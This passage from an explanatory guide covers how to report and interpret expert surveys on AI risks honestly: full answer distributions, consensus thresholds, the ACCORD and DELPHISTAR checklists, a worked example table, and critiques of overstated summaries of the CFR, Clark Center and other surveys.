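6. The p-value, with its null hypothesis in words.
7. Results for subgroups, with their sizes and a note of which comparisons the organisers had planned.
8. The anonymised answers, the questionnaire and the analysis code.

The p-value comes after the other statistics because it gives the least information about agreement. A reader who has already seen the distribution is unlikely to mistake p < 0.001 for evidence of strong consensus.

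Survey dates are easy to leave out, but in AI a few months can matter. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that recent incidents involving loss of control of frontier models had all happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results.

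The same survey shows why a percentage has to be reported with the wording that defines it. Of the respondents, 61% thought a catastrophe caused by AI was at least as likely as their personal cut-off for a push to keep the United States ahead in AI. Someone who put both the probability and the cut-off at 1% counts towards the 61%, as does someone who put both at 50%, so the figure can't be shortened to "61% expect a catastrophe".

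Reporting the full distribution of answers protects against selective quotation. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey of AI researchers, 54% said that AI has more benefits than risks, 33% that the two are roughly equal and 9% that the risks are greater. A critic could truthfully write that 42% see at least as much risk as benefit, and an enthusiast could truthfully write that only 9% think the risks are greater. Readers who have all three figures can judge both claims.

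Open data can conflict with anonymity in a small panel. If a survey has one respondent from a Korean ministry, publishing country and employer beside each answer identifies that person. The organisers can merge small categories, or publish the answers and the demographic details in separate files that nobody can link. Separate files prevent others from checking subgroup results, so merging is usually better.

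### What ACCORD and DELPHISTAR require

Two checklists from 2024 cover much of this for consensus studies. The first came from a project started because such studies were often poorly reported. The project's protocol, *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice*, gives examples of studies that don't clearly explain how they defined consensus or selected the panel.

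*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) is a 35-item checklist. It requires researchers to report how they chose and recruited panellists, how they presented each question, how they defined consensus and why, and how many people took part at each step. They must also report whether items that had already reached consensus went into later rounds, and which items they changed or removed, when and why. Reporting these last details would expose several of the ways agreement can rise without anyone being persuaded.

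*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) sets out the second checklist, DELPHISTAR. It has 38 items and is only for Delphi studies, so it covers the rounds in more detail, including the rule for ending them, the feedback respondents received and the results of each round.

Neither checklist sets a threshold, prescribes an agreement statistic or requires a confidence interval. A study can satisfy ACCORD's item on results with means or medians alone, which can hide a split panel. Both checklists call for a definition of consensus, but a definition can satisfy them without measuring agreement. For example, the chatbot study that accepted any Kendall's W with p < 0.05 as consensus would pass because it stated its rule.

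Readers can't assume that a study has followed either guideline. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* notes that no guideline for reporting Delphi studies is widely adopted yet. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* matches DELPHISTAR to the health and social sciences and ACCORD to biomedicine, so DELPHISTAR is the closer fit for a Delphi study of AI risks. ACCORD suits panels that use another consensus method, since *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* explains that it applies to all consensus methods and may be useful in the social sciences. A single-round opinion survey isn't a consensus exercise, but the guidelines' items on recruitment and wording are still worth following.

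### A model table and results paragraph

Suppose 120 researchers rate the severity of three risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and everyone rates all three.

| | Automated fraud | Faulty medical advice | Loss of control of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number answering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 6, 16, 54, 42 | 4, 16, 44, 40, 16 | 34, 20, 10, 18, 38 |
| Median | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rated it 4 or 5 (95% interval) | 80% (73% to 87%) | 47% (38% to 56%) | 47% (38% to 56%) |
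| Average gap between two respondents (95% interval) | 0.94 points (0.78 to 1.10) | 1.08 points (0.94 to 1.22) | 1.85 points (1.77 to 1.92) |
| 75% threshold, fixed before the survey | Met | Not met | Not met |

Medical advice and loss of control have the same median and the same share of high ratings. Only the distribution and the average gap show that respondents mostly gave medical advice middling ratings but were split over loss of control. Random answers on a five-point scale would give an average gap of 1.6 points, so respondents were further apart on loss of control than if they had answered at random. (Van der Eijk's A would also reveal the split. The gap is easier to explain because it is in scale points.)

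A results paragraph for this survey could read:

> We emailed all 400 authors of AI security papers at two conferences in 2025, and 120 (30%) completed the survey between 2 and 20 March 2026. We asked, "How severe will the worldwide harm from this risk be by 2030?" In February we had registered a consensus threshold, which required at least 75% of respondents to rate a risk 4 or 5. Automated fraud met it, with 80% (95% interval 73% to 87%), but the interval extends below 75%, so a similar panel might have missed the threshold. The other two risks, medical advice and loss of control, did not meet it. Respondents were divided over loss of control, which 45% rated 1 or 2 and 47% rated 4 or 5. Of all respondents, 52% rated fraud higher than medical advice, 20% rated it lower and 28% rated them equally. If respondents who rated them differently had been equally likely to rate either one higher,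 a split this uneven would be very unlikely (sign test, p < 0.001). In a planned comparison, 34% of the 50 respondents from industry and 56% of the 70 others rated loss of control 4 or 5, a gap of 22 points (4 to 39). Our questionnaire, anonymised data and code are public.

When the list of risks is longer, the paragraph should also report the average correlation between respondents' rankings and its interval before any p-value for the order.

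### Overstated sentences and their corrections

The same invented survey could produce the commonest exaggerations about expert opinion.

| Overstated | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Experts agree that loss of control is a moderate risk. | Experts were divided over loss of control: 45% rated its severity 1 or 2 out of 5, and 47% rated it 4 or 5. |
| Most AI security researchers believe that automated fraud will cause severe harm. | Of the 120 researchers who answered, 30% of those invited, 80% rated the severity of automated fraud 4 or 5 out of 5. |
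| The top AI risk is automated fraud. | Of the three risks in the survey, automated fraud had the highest average severity rating. |
| There was significant consensus on the risks (p < 0.001). | One of the three risks met the 75% threshold that the organisers had fixed in advance. |

The first overstatement is to treat a median of 3 as a shared opinion, when only ten of the 120 respondents chose 3. A claim about "most researchers" also covers people who never replied. The 96 respondents who gave fraud a high rating are 24% of the 400 invited, so the claim is true only if many of the others agree with them.

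"The top risk" omits which risks the survey listed and what it asked about them. A different risk might have come first if the survey had listed a fourth or had asked about likelihood. "Significant consensus" is the hardest of these phrases to fix, because readers take "significant" to mean large. A writer can drop "significant" and give the share, the threshold or the gap.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

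In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey about AI and world politics in 2035. In its summary, CFR wrote that the experts "disagreed on almost everything" and used the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing".

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June from CFR members and members of a network of partner institutes. They give the dates, the panel's makeup and the number of people who finished each part, which is more than many surveys publish. But they don't report how many people they invited. They also describe one result as "broad consensus" and another as "no clear consensus" without defining consensus.

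Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, rated how coherent or fragmented they expect international AI governance to be by 2035. More than 80% chose the fragmented half of the scale, whose far end means each major country runs its own competing framework. The questionnaire has no question about whether governance is failing now, and a respondent could expect fragmentation and still think some of the national frameworks will work.

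A question about domestic institutions comes closer to supporting the heading, since only 5% expected them to keep pace with AI by 2035. But respondents could also answer "neither lagging nor keeping pace", so the other 95% did not necessarily predict failure. About a third of the panel had stopped before reaching that part of the survey.

The summary also wrongly reports that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". Respondents were asked how much each of seven events would shift governance if it happened, not which was most likely. According to Brandt and Segal, more than 70% also thought that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent.

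No agreement statistic supports the claim that experts disagreed on almost everything. They did divide over whether the ability to build the most advanced AI systems will spread widely (54%) or stay concentrated (46%). Only 10% placed their answer between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale, half of what evenly spread answers would give, so this looks like a real split. But nearly 70% picked AI labs and large technology firms as the non-state actors that will gain most leverage. Two randomly chosen respondents would give the same answer about half the time, compared with about a quarter if everyone chose at random among the four named options.

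Age accounts for part of the split. Among the 65 respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of the 95 aged 65 or over, a gap of 29 points (95% interval 14 to 44). Weighting the three main age groups equally raises the share of the panel expecting concentration from 46% to 49%, so the small majority for wide diffusion depends partly on how many older people answered.

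Brandt and Segal report a mean of 32 for governance, on a scale where low scores mean little coherence, but their note on coding puts "fully coherent" at 0. They explain that they oriented the charts for readability. A reader who combined the mean with the coding note would conclude that the panel expected fairly coherent governance, the opposite of the main result.

The strongest sentence the data support is: "Of 362 mostly North American respondents from CFR's network, more than 80% expected international AI governance in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent."

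### The economists' poll and the November survey

The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago, regularly polls over 80 economists in the United States and Europe. Its *AI Risks* (2026), a September column by Duncan Weldon, opens with the recent public alarm about human extinction. It then introduces the economists' poll on a different risk, which is that AI investment has grown so large that a reversal could damage the whole economy. The poll isn't evidence of how economists rank the dangers of AI, though someone who saw only the column's title might cite it that way.

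A citation of the poll should include the exact statement, the panel that judged it and the full spread of answers, including uncertain ones. Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* explains that since September 2022, "substantial" in its polls has meant an effect large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved. If the statement uses that word, replacing it with "large" or "serious" in a summary changes what the panel was asked. The column's title and framing alone support only this summary: "A Clark Center poll discussed in September 2026 asked economists how worrying the AI investment boom is for the economy."

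The third survey shows the problem with second-hand results. In the summary of the November article mentioned earlier, Sandle writes that more than half of the AI researchers questioned "favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development". That summary doesn't name the survey or give its sample, response rate or wording, so it doesn't help readers find the original, which they need before they can compare the result with UCL's or call it a change in opinion.

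The result also combines two policies. The 55% could mean that 50% want to slow development and 5% want to stop it, or the other way round, and a government would respond to these very differently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans distinguish between the two, wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. Without the original, the strongest defensible sentence is: "In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured either slowing or stopping frontier AI development."

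### When there is room for only one number

A reasonable objection is that policymakers need one headline number. A minister with a one-page briefing won't study histograms, and if the organisers don't choose a number, a journalist or press officer will. The organisers understand their data best, so they should choose the number themselves, based on the decision it has to inform.

| Purpose | Number that misleads least | What it can still hide |
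|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to work on first | Share of respondents who put the risk in their top three | Serious risks just outside many people's top three |
| Deciding whether a risk is tolerable | Share who put it above a level fixed in advance | How far above or below the level people are |
| Showing whether experts agree about one risk | Share who take the opposite view from the largest group | How many people are in the middle |
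| Showing whether experts agree on the order | Average correlation between two respondents | Camps, and agreement limited to the top of the list |
| Giving a typical forecast | Median probability | The whole spread |
| Calculating expected losses | Mean probability | A few very high forecasts that dominate it |
| Comparing two groups | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement within each group |

The third row, the opposing share, is the least familiar but the most useful for preventing false claims of consensus. For loss of control in the model survey, the largest group was the 47% who gave high ratings, while an opposing 45% gave low ones. Including that 45% in a headline would make it clear that the experts disagreed. For automated fraud, the opposing share is 7%.

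None of these numbers suits every purpose. A mean probability may be the right input for an expected-loss calculation, but a newspaper may print it as what "experts believe". Organisers can make such reuse less likely by stating the number of respondents and the question in the headline sentence: "96 of 120 researchers rated the severity of automated fraud 4 or 5 out of 5." That sentence takes one line of the briefing, and a p-value would add nothing the minister could use.
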